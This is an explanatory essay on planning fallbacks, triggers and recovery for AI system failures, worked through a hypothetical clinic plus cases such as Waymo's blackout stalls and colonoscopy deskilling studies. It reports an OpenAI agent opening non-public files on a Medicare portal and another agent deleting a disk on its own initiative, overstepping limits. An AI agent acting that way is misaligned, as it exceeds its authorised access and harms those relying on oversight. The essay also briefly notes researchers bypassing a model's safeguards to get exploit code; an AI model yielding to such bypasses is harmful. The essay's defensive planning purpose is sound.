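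In the other incident, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates the access to June 18 and OpenAI's notice to the government to September 10. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing OpenAI's account, says the company discovered the access in mid-August. OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to detect the access and almost four more to tell the government, 84 days in all.

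The government hadn't detected the access on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. If the agent had accessed them, the loss of privacy would have been irreversible long before anyone could respond.

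When one organisation discovers an error and another has to deal with it, any delay in passing on the news delays the response. OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it gave Australian agencies a detailed account, and it later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Knight's technicians had likewise put diagnosis first. A short, incomplete warning in August would have given the government nearly four more weeks to secure the portal and look for other damage.

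### Which actions need a delay

One objection is that delays make automation much less useful, since people use AI systems partly for their speed. Holding all 1,000 of the clinic's daily replies for 30 minutes each would add a total of 500 hours of waiting a day. If a nurse also had to approve every reply, it might take her no longer to write some of them herself.

This is a good reason not to delay everything. The clinic can send replies about opening hours at once, because a mistake is usually easy to correct. If a fifth of its replies concern medication, holding only those for half an hour adds 100 hours of waiting across 200 patients, few of whom need an answer sooner. The clinic should send a message about chest pain straight to a nurse, because waiting can itself do lasting harm.

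Abdelwahab advises making "the destructive thing slow" and "the recoverable thing fast". Some delays are hardly noticeable. When a customer deletes a disk at Railway, it can become unavailable immediately while the company keeps the data for another 48 hours, which mainly requires extra storage. Combs set up something similar for a cleaning company, where a second agent copies new records into a temporary store so that an employee can undo a mistaken change.

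Holding every order for 30 minutes is unworkable in share trading, but a volume limit has almost no effect until the system reaches it. The right limit is hard to choose, though. If Knight had set its limit too low, it could have stopped legitimate trading on an ordinary busy morning, and the company would have needed another way to serve its customers.

The objection is harder to answer when an agent can choose its own actions. Crane's agent was doing a routine job on a test system, which nobody would have thought worth delaying, and it decided on its own to delete a disk. An organisation therefore has to base delays on what an agent can do with its access, including any keys it might find, as well as on its assigned task.

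## What a contingency plan contains

Catching an error in time helps only if staff know what to do next. The fifth premise is that a workable fallback exists, meaning another way to do the work when nobody can use the AI system. In the first imagined clinic, staff found out too late that they had none. Dai and colleagues describe a fallback as "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response", so the clinic has to plan most of it before it is needed.

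*AI incident response plans*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists questions that employees should be able to answer if something went wrong today, including what counts as an incident, whom to notify at each stage, and who can decide to pause operations. The last question is harder than it seems because people use "switch it off" to mean several different things.

### Five different responses

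| Response | What it means at the clinic | When it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The system writes no more drafts | Patients' messages keep arriving |
| Running with reduced functions | The system drafts replies about opening hours but not about medication | The fault affects every kind of reply |
| Switching to another system | Another company's model writes the drafts | Both models read the same outdated medication list |
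| Returning to manual work | Nurses write the replies | There are too few nurses for 1,000 replies a day |
| Rollback | A technician restores an earlier version of the model or its data | Patients have already acted on wrong replies |

Most incidents require a combination of responses. When the clinic finds that the system has been reading an outdated list, it can stop the system from drafting replies about medication, have nurses write those, and let the system keep drafting the rest. If a fifth of the clinic's 1,000 daily replies are about medication, nurses would have to write 200 a day, which takes ten hours at three minutes each.

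Rollback is the right response when a new version has caused the trouble and the old one still works. In this case the model hasn't changed, so rolling it back would achieve nothing, and restoring an older copy of the list would make the errors worse. Even when rollback works, it repairs only the software or the data, and someone still has to phone the patients.

Switching to another system allows replies to continue, but the clinic has to prepare for it. The second model needs its own instructions, access to records and tests. If the clinic has never used it on live messages, staff will start depending on it without knowing how often it errs.

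### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose a driverless car is halfway across a junction when low sun blinds its cameras. If its designers made it stop whenever the cameras fail, it won't run anyone over, but it will block two lanes, where an ambulance may need to pass and a lorry may hit it from the side. It would usually be safer for the car to creep forward another ten metres and pull over. But if a cyclist has just fallen in front of it, moving at all could kill him.

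The safe response therefore depends on where the car is and what is around it, which blinded cameras can't show. The designers need a fallback that works without the cameras, such as radar that detects nearby obstacles. Remote operators could also help, but only if the company employs enough of them. If a power cut disables the traffic lights and strands 200 cars at once, and ten operators need two minutes for each car, the last car will block its junction for 40 minutes.

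*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, points out that a failure can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan. It lists recovery, safe termination and human assistance as things to prepare for.

The hospital pump described earlier raises the same problem, because stopping it when the AI system fails could kill a patient whose blood pressure would collapse without the drug. The hospital should disconnect the AI system, leave the pump running at the last rate a clinician approved, and call a nurse. A plan therefore has to treat stopping the AI system and stopping the service as separate decisions and cover both.

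Stopping is much safer at the clinic because an unsent draft harms nobody by itself, but stopping still carries some risk. If a woman reports chest pain a minute before drafting stops, someone has to notice her message among hundreds of others.

### Signals, triggers and actions

Dai and colleagues propose that organisations decide on these responses in advance, using a loop of signals, triggers and actions. A signal is something the organisation measures, a trigger is the value at which it responds, and an action is the response. The actions become stricter if the problem continues. When a signal crosses a hard limit, the organisation restricts what the system is allowed to do. If the signal keeps crossing it, the system reverts to a more conservative way of working. If the risk stays high, a person has to authorise each of the system's own actions before it takes effect. Each time it responds,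 the organisation logs the state of the system, the trigger, the action and the reason.

The paper's example is an AI system that orders stock for a distribution centre. The company watches for signs such as longer delivery times, or orders that swing much more than customer demand does. When one of these crosses its threshold, a simple rule takes over and orders just enough to bring stock back to a fixed level. If the problem persists, an authorised person has to approve the orders.

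Choosing the thresholds involves a trade-off. Dai and colleagues list four things to balance: missed problems, false alarms, delay in detection and the work that reviews create. They don't give figures, but the clinic's numbers show how the trade-off works. The clinic's first plan had a single trigger, which was more than 30 held drafts before noon. On a normal day the checking program holds 12 drafts, about six of them in the morning. If the number varies only by chance, the formula used for the evening sample gives these results:

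| Held drafts before noon that trigger a response | False alarms | Chance of a response on the first morning if held drafts triple | Chance if they rise fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | About seven a year | 95% | Over 99% |
| 15 | About one in two years | 79% | Over 99% |
| 20 | Practically none | 35% | 98% |
| 31 | Practically none | 0.3% | 45% |

The original trigger was much too high. It would almost never have fired when held drafts tripled, and even when they rose fivefold, it would have failed to fire on the first morning more than half the time.

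A trigger at 12 is far more sensitive, and whether its false alarms matter depends on the action it starts. If a nurse only has to read the held drafts and look for a common cause, seven false alarms take up about four hours a year. If each one switches off medication drafting for the afternoon, when about 100 of those messages arrive, they take up more than 35 hours and delay hundreds of correct replies. It therefore makes sense to pair a sensitive trigger with an action that takes little time and save disruptive actions for stronger evidence.

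A second high count the next morning is one form of stronger evidence. By chance, the program would hold 12 or more drafts on two mornings in a row only about once in seven years. If held drafts had tripled, it would do so on the first two mornings 89% of the time. Waiting for the second morning delays the clinic's response by a day but avoids nearly all the false alarms.

An unusually low count can also be a warning. If the program is working, a day with no drafts held before noon should happen only about once a year. When it does happen, it may be more likely that the program has stopped working.

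### The clinic's plan

Held drafts reveal only the errors that the program can recognise, so the clinic needs several signals that can fail separately.

| What the clinic watches | Threshold | Response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts held before noon | None | Send a test draft with a wrong dose to see whether the program holds it | Any nurse |
| Drafts held before noon | 12 | Read the held drafts and look for a common cause | Any nurse |
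| Drafts held before noon | 20, or at least 12 on two mornings running | Stop drafting on medication; two named nurses answer by hand | Lead nurse or her deputy |
| Drafts held before noon | More than 30 | Stop all drafting | Lead nurse or her deputy |
| Age of the medication list | More than one day | Stop drafting on medication | Nobody; the software does it |
| Errors in the evening sample | The running score reaches its alarm level | Stop drafting on the affected subject | Practice manager |
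| Serious harm to a patient after a wrong reply | One case | Stop drafting on that subject until a doctor has reviewed the case | Any member of staff |

The last column matters as much as the thresholds. Marcus Schabacker, head of the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, asked "Who has the authority?" in a talk covered by Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). The article distinguishes three powers: to override the system immediately, to suspend it across a whole unit, and to decide that it is safe to use again. At the clinic, permission to stop the system should be easy to get and permission to restart it harder, because a needless stop wastes some hours of work, while a premature restart can hurt patients. This reasoning doesn't hold for the pump or the car, where stopping can do the greater harm.

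#### The first hour

Suppose the drafting system and the checking program have both been reading an outdated medication list for 14 days when a new alert on the list's age reveals the problem. The software stops writing drafts about medication, and the lead nurse cancels any that are waiting to go out. She then sends a test message to confirm that the system has stopped.

By a quarter past ten, the two nurses on the rota have left their other work to go through the unanswered medication messages, urgent ones first. A technician copies the logs, the system's instructions and the outdated list before anyone makes repairs, which could erase the evidence of which replies were wrong. The receptionists get a short note telling them to put callers with medication questions through to a nurse. By eleven, the practice manager and a doctor have decided whether the fault could affect other subjects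 and whether the rota can cover the rest of the day.

IAPP recommends that staff address the immediate damage first and then stop or pause the system. That order is right if a patient is in danger and only one person is available. Otherwise the clinic should stop the system first, which Knight Capital's technicians failed to do. Stopping it takes a few seconds and prevents more wrong replies while staff deal with the earlier ones.

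#### Finding and telling patients

In 14 days the clinic has sent about 2,800 replies on medication, and rereading them all would take 140 hours. The fault affects only patients whose prescription changes had not yet reached the system's copy of the list, and the technician can search for these patients. If there are 140 such patients, rereading the replies to them would take the nurses seven hours.

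This search works only if the clinic has kept the right records. In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) describe health apps whose AI systems keep learning from users. They want developers to be able to trace every decision through logs and software versions, and to replay a recorded state to confirm that it produces the same output. A language model may answer the same message differently each time, so the clinic should also save the reply it sent, the model version and the date of the medication list.

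If the nurses find 60 wrong replies, calling each patient for ten minutes will take another ten hours. They should start with patients whose medicines are most dangerous at the wrong dose. A phone call is better than a message because the patient can say whether she has followed the advice and how she feels. The nurse tells her what was wrong, what she should do now and whom to call if she feels ill. The plan also needs a next step for patients who don't answer, such as calling again that evening and then having a doctor decide whether to send someone to the patient's home.

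Some faults have no identifying feature that the clinic can search for. If the system has been falsely reassuring patients for unknown reasons, the clinic can only pick out the riskiest topics, such as chest pain and breathlessness, and read every reply that told patients asking about them to wait.

#### What the clinic must show before restarting

After the live list is connected, the technician first runs the 60 messages again to see whether the system now gives the right doses. IAPP also advises looking for other systems that depend on the faulty one or supply it. The clinic might find that its appointment reminders use the same outdated list.

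The system then needs a test on new messages. While the nurses answer medication questions by hand, the system can write drafts that nobody sends. At 200 such messages a day, the clinic will have 300 pairs of drafts and nurses' replies to compare in a day and a half, and the replies will help reviewers notice anything the drafts leave out.

A realistic condition is that, of 300 drafts, none contains an outdated prescription and no more than ten contain any error that matters. Requiring 300 drafts without an error would be too strict, because a system that errs on its usual 2% of medication questions would pass only about once in 400 attempts. That system would make about six errors in 300 drafts and stay within the limit of ten 96% of the time. A system with twice the usual error rate would still stay within the limit about a third of the time, so the clinic should begin with 50 medication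 replies a day and watch them closely before returning to 200.

A doctor who didn't work on the repair should make the final decision. If nobody has found the cause, the system can go back to drafting replies about opening hours, while the nurses keep handling the medication questions.

### When the system is unavailable

A system outage needs a different plan. In ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026), the second-ranked hazard is being unprepared for a sudden loss of access to electronic systems. The first is the misuse of AI chatbots, which can give wrong answers.

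| | The system is wrong | The system is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| How staff find out | From a check, a sample or a patient, often late | Drafts stop appearing |
| First task | Stop the affected drafts | Sort the waiting messages by urgency |
| Replies already sent | Staff have to find and correct the wrong ones | Usually need no action |
| What limits the response | Time to trace and call patients | Nursing hours |
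| Main risk at restart | The same error returns | The system answers old messages again or uses data from before the outage |

Two nurses working eight hours each have 16 hours in total. Sorting 1,000 messages at 30 seconds each takes more than eight of them, which leaves time for about 150 replies. The other 850 messages wait, and another 1,000 arrive the next day. So the plan has to state which messages the clinic will answer that day, what it will tell the other patients, and when it will bring in more staff. An automatic notice could give patients a number to call for urgent problems and warn them that other replies will take several days.

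Manual work also depends on systems that the same outage may disable. If the clinic's network is down, the nurses can't see prescriptions, so they can't safely answer questions about doses. A recent read-only copy of the records on a separate computer would let them carry on. The copy would be slightly out of date, so they would need to ask patients about recent changes.

When the system returns, its queue may hold hundreds of messages that nurses have already answered by phone. Someone has to remove them before the system starts replying, or patients will get a second reply that may contradict what the nurse told them.

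### What official texts require

Official texts differ in whether they require a fallback or only oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override their outputs and halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. This works for the clinic, but a safe state is hard to find for the car in the junction. Article 72 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime.

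Article 15 comes closest to requiring a fallback. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup plan is optional. A hospital could therefore buy a system that satisfies all three articles and still have nobody to do the work when it fails.

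Articles 14 and 15 don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (National Law Review). It is less clear whether Article 72 applies yet. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* doesn't list it among the exceptions to the general starting date of August 2, 2026. But the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

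The amendment also largely exempts high-risk systems in use before those dates unless their design changes significantly, though suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Kopanitsa found that hospital systems became less accurate without anyone changing them, so a system can become less accurate and still be exempt.

American texts on AI mention fallbacks more directly but mostly have less legal force. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. It calls for ways to disengage or deactivate a system that isn't performing as intended, clear responsibility for doing so, and contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, binds federal agencies. For AI that has a major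 effect on people's rights or safety, it requires monitoring, human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. A fail-safe may stop a system without providing a fallback. For example, an agency could meet the fail-safe requirement by halting a system that processes benefit claims, leaving claimants waiting for their money.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad published nonbinding guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, design AI so that its failure doesn't disrupt critical operations, and include AI in their incident plans.

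The firmest duty to have a fallback is in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which isn't specifically about AI. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have plans for keeping critical functions running when computer systems fail, and to test those plans at least once a year. They also need exit strategies for the suppliers that support those functions, including alternatives they could move to. These duties cover an AI system if a critical function depends on it, although, as Shelby argued, rules about disruption may not cover a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers.

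| Text | Legal force | Oversight or monitoring | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Only a safe way to stop |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not its subject | Optional |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Binding, but with little effect yet | Required of suppliers | None |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended for failures of high-risk outside systems |
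| M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies | Required for high-impact AI | A fail-safe, where practicable |
| CISA and partners | Advisory | Recommended | Recommended |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding on EU financial firms | Required for computer systems generally | Required for critical functions |

### Learning from incidents

After the medication incident, the clinic should write down what happened before it decides why. Gao and colleagues do this in their example of a robot that closes its gripper without securing a cup. They record only that the grasp missed, because the cause could be an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grip or a late movement. If the clinic's first report lists the cause as "AI error", staff may never look at the medication list. A more useful report contains the reply, the correct dose, how someone found the error, how long that took and how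 long the clinic took to respond. These details show whether the clinic should change the system, a check or a threshold in the plan.

Near misses belong in the same record. The 12 wrong drafts that the program stops each day harm nobody, but they can reveal a fault before it produces an error that the program can't catch.

A clinic sees only its own incidents, but another clinic using the same product may have found the same fault months earlier. In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports about medical devices since 1972, to errors and near misses involving AI (ECRI, 2026). The service is free and confidential. ECRI says its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. When they identify a safety risk, they warn manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. The network accepts reports of incorrect outputs that staff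 caught before they reached a patient, so a clinic can warn others without waiting for an injury.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures aren't error rates, since nobody counted the outputs. The 35% who weren't sure may be the most worrying result, because people can't report errors they don't recognise.

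Fear of blame keeps other errors out of the record. In ECRI's list of the ten most pressing threats to patient safety for the year, failure to recognise and report harm ranks fifth and a culture of blame ranks eighth (Heath, 2026). Confidential reporting may help with blame, but it can't show how common an error is, because that also depends on how many replies the product has written. Ten reports in a million replies may be less alarming than three in a thousand.

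A second ECRI project could supply some of the missing totals. In December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration, which has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled medical devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from devices in use at American hospitals and publish the results in an online tool. If data collection starts only after hospital recruitment ends in March 2027, the full year's results won't be ready before spring 2028. Software that only drafts messages may not count as a medical device, in which case the project wouldn't cover it and the clinic would still have to rely on its own records and on reports from other users.

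## Whether fallbacks work when they are needed

The clinic's fallback plan is for two named nurses to answer medication questions by hand whenever the drafting system stops. This plan could fail in three ways. The network fault that stops the system might also lock the nurses out of the prescription records. The nurses might be able to work but have far more messages than they can answer. Or, after two years of approving drafts, they might have become slow or unreliable at writing replies themselves.

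The first problem is a shared cause. As with two AI checkers, separate figures for each part don't reveal how often both fail together:

hours with neither = hours the AI system is down × share of those hours in which the fallback is down too

Suppose the drafting system is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the records are too. If the two fail independently, the clinic has neither for about 53 minutes a year. If both run on the same network, and the records are therefore down for a tenth of the system's outage, the clinic has neither for almost nine hours. To find such links, the clinic has to list what the system and the fallback both depend on, such as power, logins and suppliers. With such a list, PocketOS would have found that its backups were on the same disk as its live data.

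### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis in the city stopped. Fortune (2025) describes some that halted with their hazard lights blinking and failed to cross, and others that stopped in the middle of an intersection, so drivers had to swerve around them.

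According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Mass Transit explains that a car sometimes sends a request for confirmation before crossing, which a person has to answer. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages. This time they came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

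Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays, but invented figures show how such a backlog can build up. Suppose one crossing in ten prompts a request, so that 7,000 crossings produce 700. Five operators who need three minutes for each request can answer 100 an hour. If the requests arrive evenly over seven hours, the operators can just keep up. If 350 of them arrive in the first hour, 250 cars are still waiting when it ends, and the last of them will wait two and a half hours. A company that plans only for the daily total will therefore have too few people for the first hour.

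Answering requests in order may not clear the streets either. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the first car to request help is stuck behind the tenth, answering the first achieves nothing until someone has dealt with the tenth. According to the analysis, this may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

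As the outage went on, Waymo paused its service in the area, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures.

The update reduces the demand for human help. That is probably more practical than employing hundreds of people for a rare event, but it also means that cars make some decisions that a person used to confirm. To know whether the change was safe, Waymo would have to examine the crossings where cars no longer ask for confirmation. It published its account within days of the power cut, when it had no results from a later outage.

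### A model withdrawn without notice

A supplier can also withdraw an AI system that is working normally. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. That Friday, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from both models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and it couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

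The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic maintains that this exposed no unusual capability, because less capable models did the same in its own tests.

Reports differ on how long the suspension lasted because they use different end dates. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Customers regained access through Anthropic's own services on July 1, which gives the 19 days that McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Some American organisations were allowed to use Mythos 5 again after June 26.

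A customer who had planned to switch from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 would have lost both, because they share an underlying model and the same order covered them. Anthropic's other models remained available, so an older one could have served as a fallback. An older model wouldn't help if an order or outage affected the whole company, so a second supplier would give more protection.

Anthropic's account doesn't cover how many customers had a fallback or how much work they lost during the suspension. The suspension was also a fairly easy test, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers could have dismantled their previous arrangements. A clinic that had used one model for two years would have been in a worse position, with no notice and only a weekend to find a replacement.

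The clinic might also have had to compete for help. Suppose 20 clinics use the same drafting product, and each plans to hire two nurses from the same agency if it fails. The agency usually has ten nurses free, which is plenty when one clinic has a problem. When the supplier withdraws the model, the clinics ask for 40 nurses at once. Each clinic's plan would have looked sound when reviewed on its own.

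One way to avoid losing all access is to make a partial shutdown possible. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to verify users' nationality. With a reliable nationality check, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving Americans.

The restored model also behaved differently because Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique but flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A customer therefore had reason to test Fable 5 again before relying on it, just as the clinic tests its drafting system before a restart.

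### Bainbridge's irony

The third problem is that people may no longer be able to do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, yet still leave people the tasks that designers don't know how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

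Operators keep a skill by using it, and automation leaves them few chances to do so. When they have to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so they need more skill than the ordinary job required. They also need to know what the plant has been doing, which takes time to work out if they haven't been controlling it. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience.

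The most reliable automation may require the most operator training, because operators rarely get to practise on real problems. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that was impossible, they would need a simulator, although it could not reproduce faults that nobody had foreseen.

At the clinic, a nurse who answered messages for ten years before the AI system arrived can probably still answer them without it, but a nurse who joined last year has only ever edited its drafts. The rota doesn't show which nurses have experience writing replies themselves.

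### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known test of this argument in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

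Before the centres had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days without it. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

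Other changes could explain some or all of the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier and their patients different. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as would be expected if their initial rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill.

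Doctors who replied in the journal disagreed about what the fall would mean if it was real. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths practise spotting them less and may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The shift becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI, and feared that trainees might learn to wait for its markings instead of learning to search. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that the study was "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials.

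A later trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, which isn't directly comparable with the Polish measure.

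| Group | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they used AI. Their detection rate was also higher in the last phase than in the first, but this difference almost disappeared after adjustment for the patients they saw. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. All seven had gained many months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

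The trial doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI.

If so, the Polish study is the better guide to an outage, which begins while people are still used to the system. The Norwegian doctors' last phase lasted months, so a bad first week could be lost in the average. When a clinic's drafting system fails, its nurses need to write good replies that same day.

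There is little evidence either way. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of deskilling and found it only in the Polish study. Neither study observed a real outage. Searching for growths on a screen is also a different skill from answering patients' questions.

### What organisations have tested

Surveys suggest that few organisations have tested their plans for AI failures. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a study of 25 technology and security leaders by theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm. Nineteen had AI agents in live use, and none of those let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had tested an AI or agent incident scenario, and 11 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what their agents had done.

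Those four include organisations that had run only a partial exercise, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap* (2026). Even if the 25 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The study used in-depth interviews, which are better for learning how people think about recovery than for measuring how common testing is. theCUBE Research conducted the interviews for its own summit on the subject, and the company behind theCUBE also publishes SiliconANGLE, where both articles appeared.

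Several larger surveys have similar commercial ties. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* covers a report by ISACA, a professional association that recommends an AI maturity model from an institute it owns. Rubrik, which sells a tool for undoing agents' actions, supported the survey in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026). SC Media's *Organizations unprepared for AI incidents despite widespread adoption* summarises research by CYGNVS, which sells incident-management software, and the insurance broker Marsh. The survey in IT-Online's *Beware the gap between perceived AI readiness and DR capability* (2026) comes from the backup company Keepit.

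| Reported by | Who answered | Result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infosecurity Magazine | Cybersecurity professionals | 71% of organisations have run no AI incident exercise | The exercises include phishing and data leaks, which don't test a fallback |
| Economist Enterprise | More than 800 business decision-makers whose organisations use agents | 30% have "robust, fully tested rollback capabilities" | Whether people could do the agents' work |
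| SC Media | More than 9,500 survey responses in 21 industries | 67% have never tested recovery under real conditions | Whether the tests covered AI failures |
| IT-Online | Senior IT decision-makers | 32% test their recovery plans monthly | How many test less often, and whether they include AI |

Survey answers about recovery plans can depend on how the question is worded. In Keepit's survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their recovery plan covered AI agents, but 52% had doubts about whether it did, so at least 46% must have reported both. Someone citing only one of these figures could make organisations seem either well prepared or badly exposed.

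None of these surveys reports how often a fallback for an AI system worked when an organisation needed it. Dell's *Cyber Resilience Confidence vs. Capability Gap* comes closest, but it concerns cyberattacks. Among organisations that simulated recovery at least monthly, 61% had recovered successfully, compared with 38% of those that ran simulations less often. Practice may have helped, but organisations that run monthly simulations probably also have more staff and money. Dell also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells recovery products. Testing a fallback is still sensible, but these figures can't show how much it improves the chance of recovery.

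### Switching the system off on purpose

The most direct test is to stop using the AI system for a while and measure how much work people get done without it. The clinic could begin with medication questions on one afternoon, when about 100 arrive. The system would keep writing drafts that nobody sees, and the lead nurse could bring it back at once if an urgent message had waited more than 30 minutes.

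The clinic's plan assumes that a nurse needs three minutes for a reply. Suppose the nurses take six, because they have to look up details that the drafts used to supply. The results might look like this:

| | What the plan assumed | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| Replies two nurses can write in four hours | 160 | 80 |
| Messages left at the end of the afternoon | 0 | 20 |
| Nursing time for a full day's 200 messages | 10 hours | 20 hours |

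The clinic's two nurses have 16 hours a day between them, four fewer than the work requires. The clinic had thought they had six to spare. In a real outage they would answer 160 of the 200 messages each day, and after five days 200 patients would be waiting. A third nurse would solve the problem, but the clinic has to find one before the outage.

The nurses' replies must be accurate as well as fast. A doctor can check this by reviewing the 80 replies mixed with AI drafts, without knowing which are which. If she finds no errors that matter in the nurses' replies, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound on their error rate of 3/80, or about 4%. That bound is too high to show that the nurses are as accurate as the system, which errs on 2% of its drafts. Four afternoons like this, with 320 replies and no such errors, would lower it to about 0.9%.

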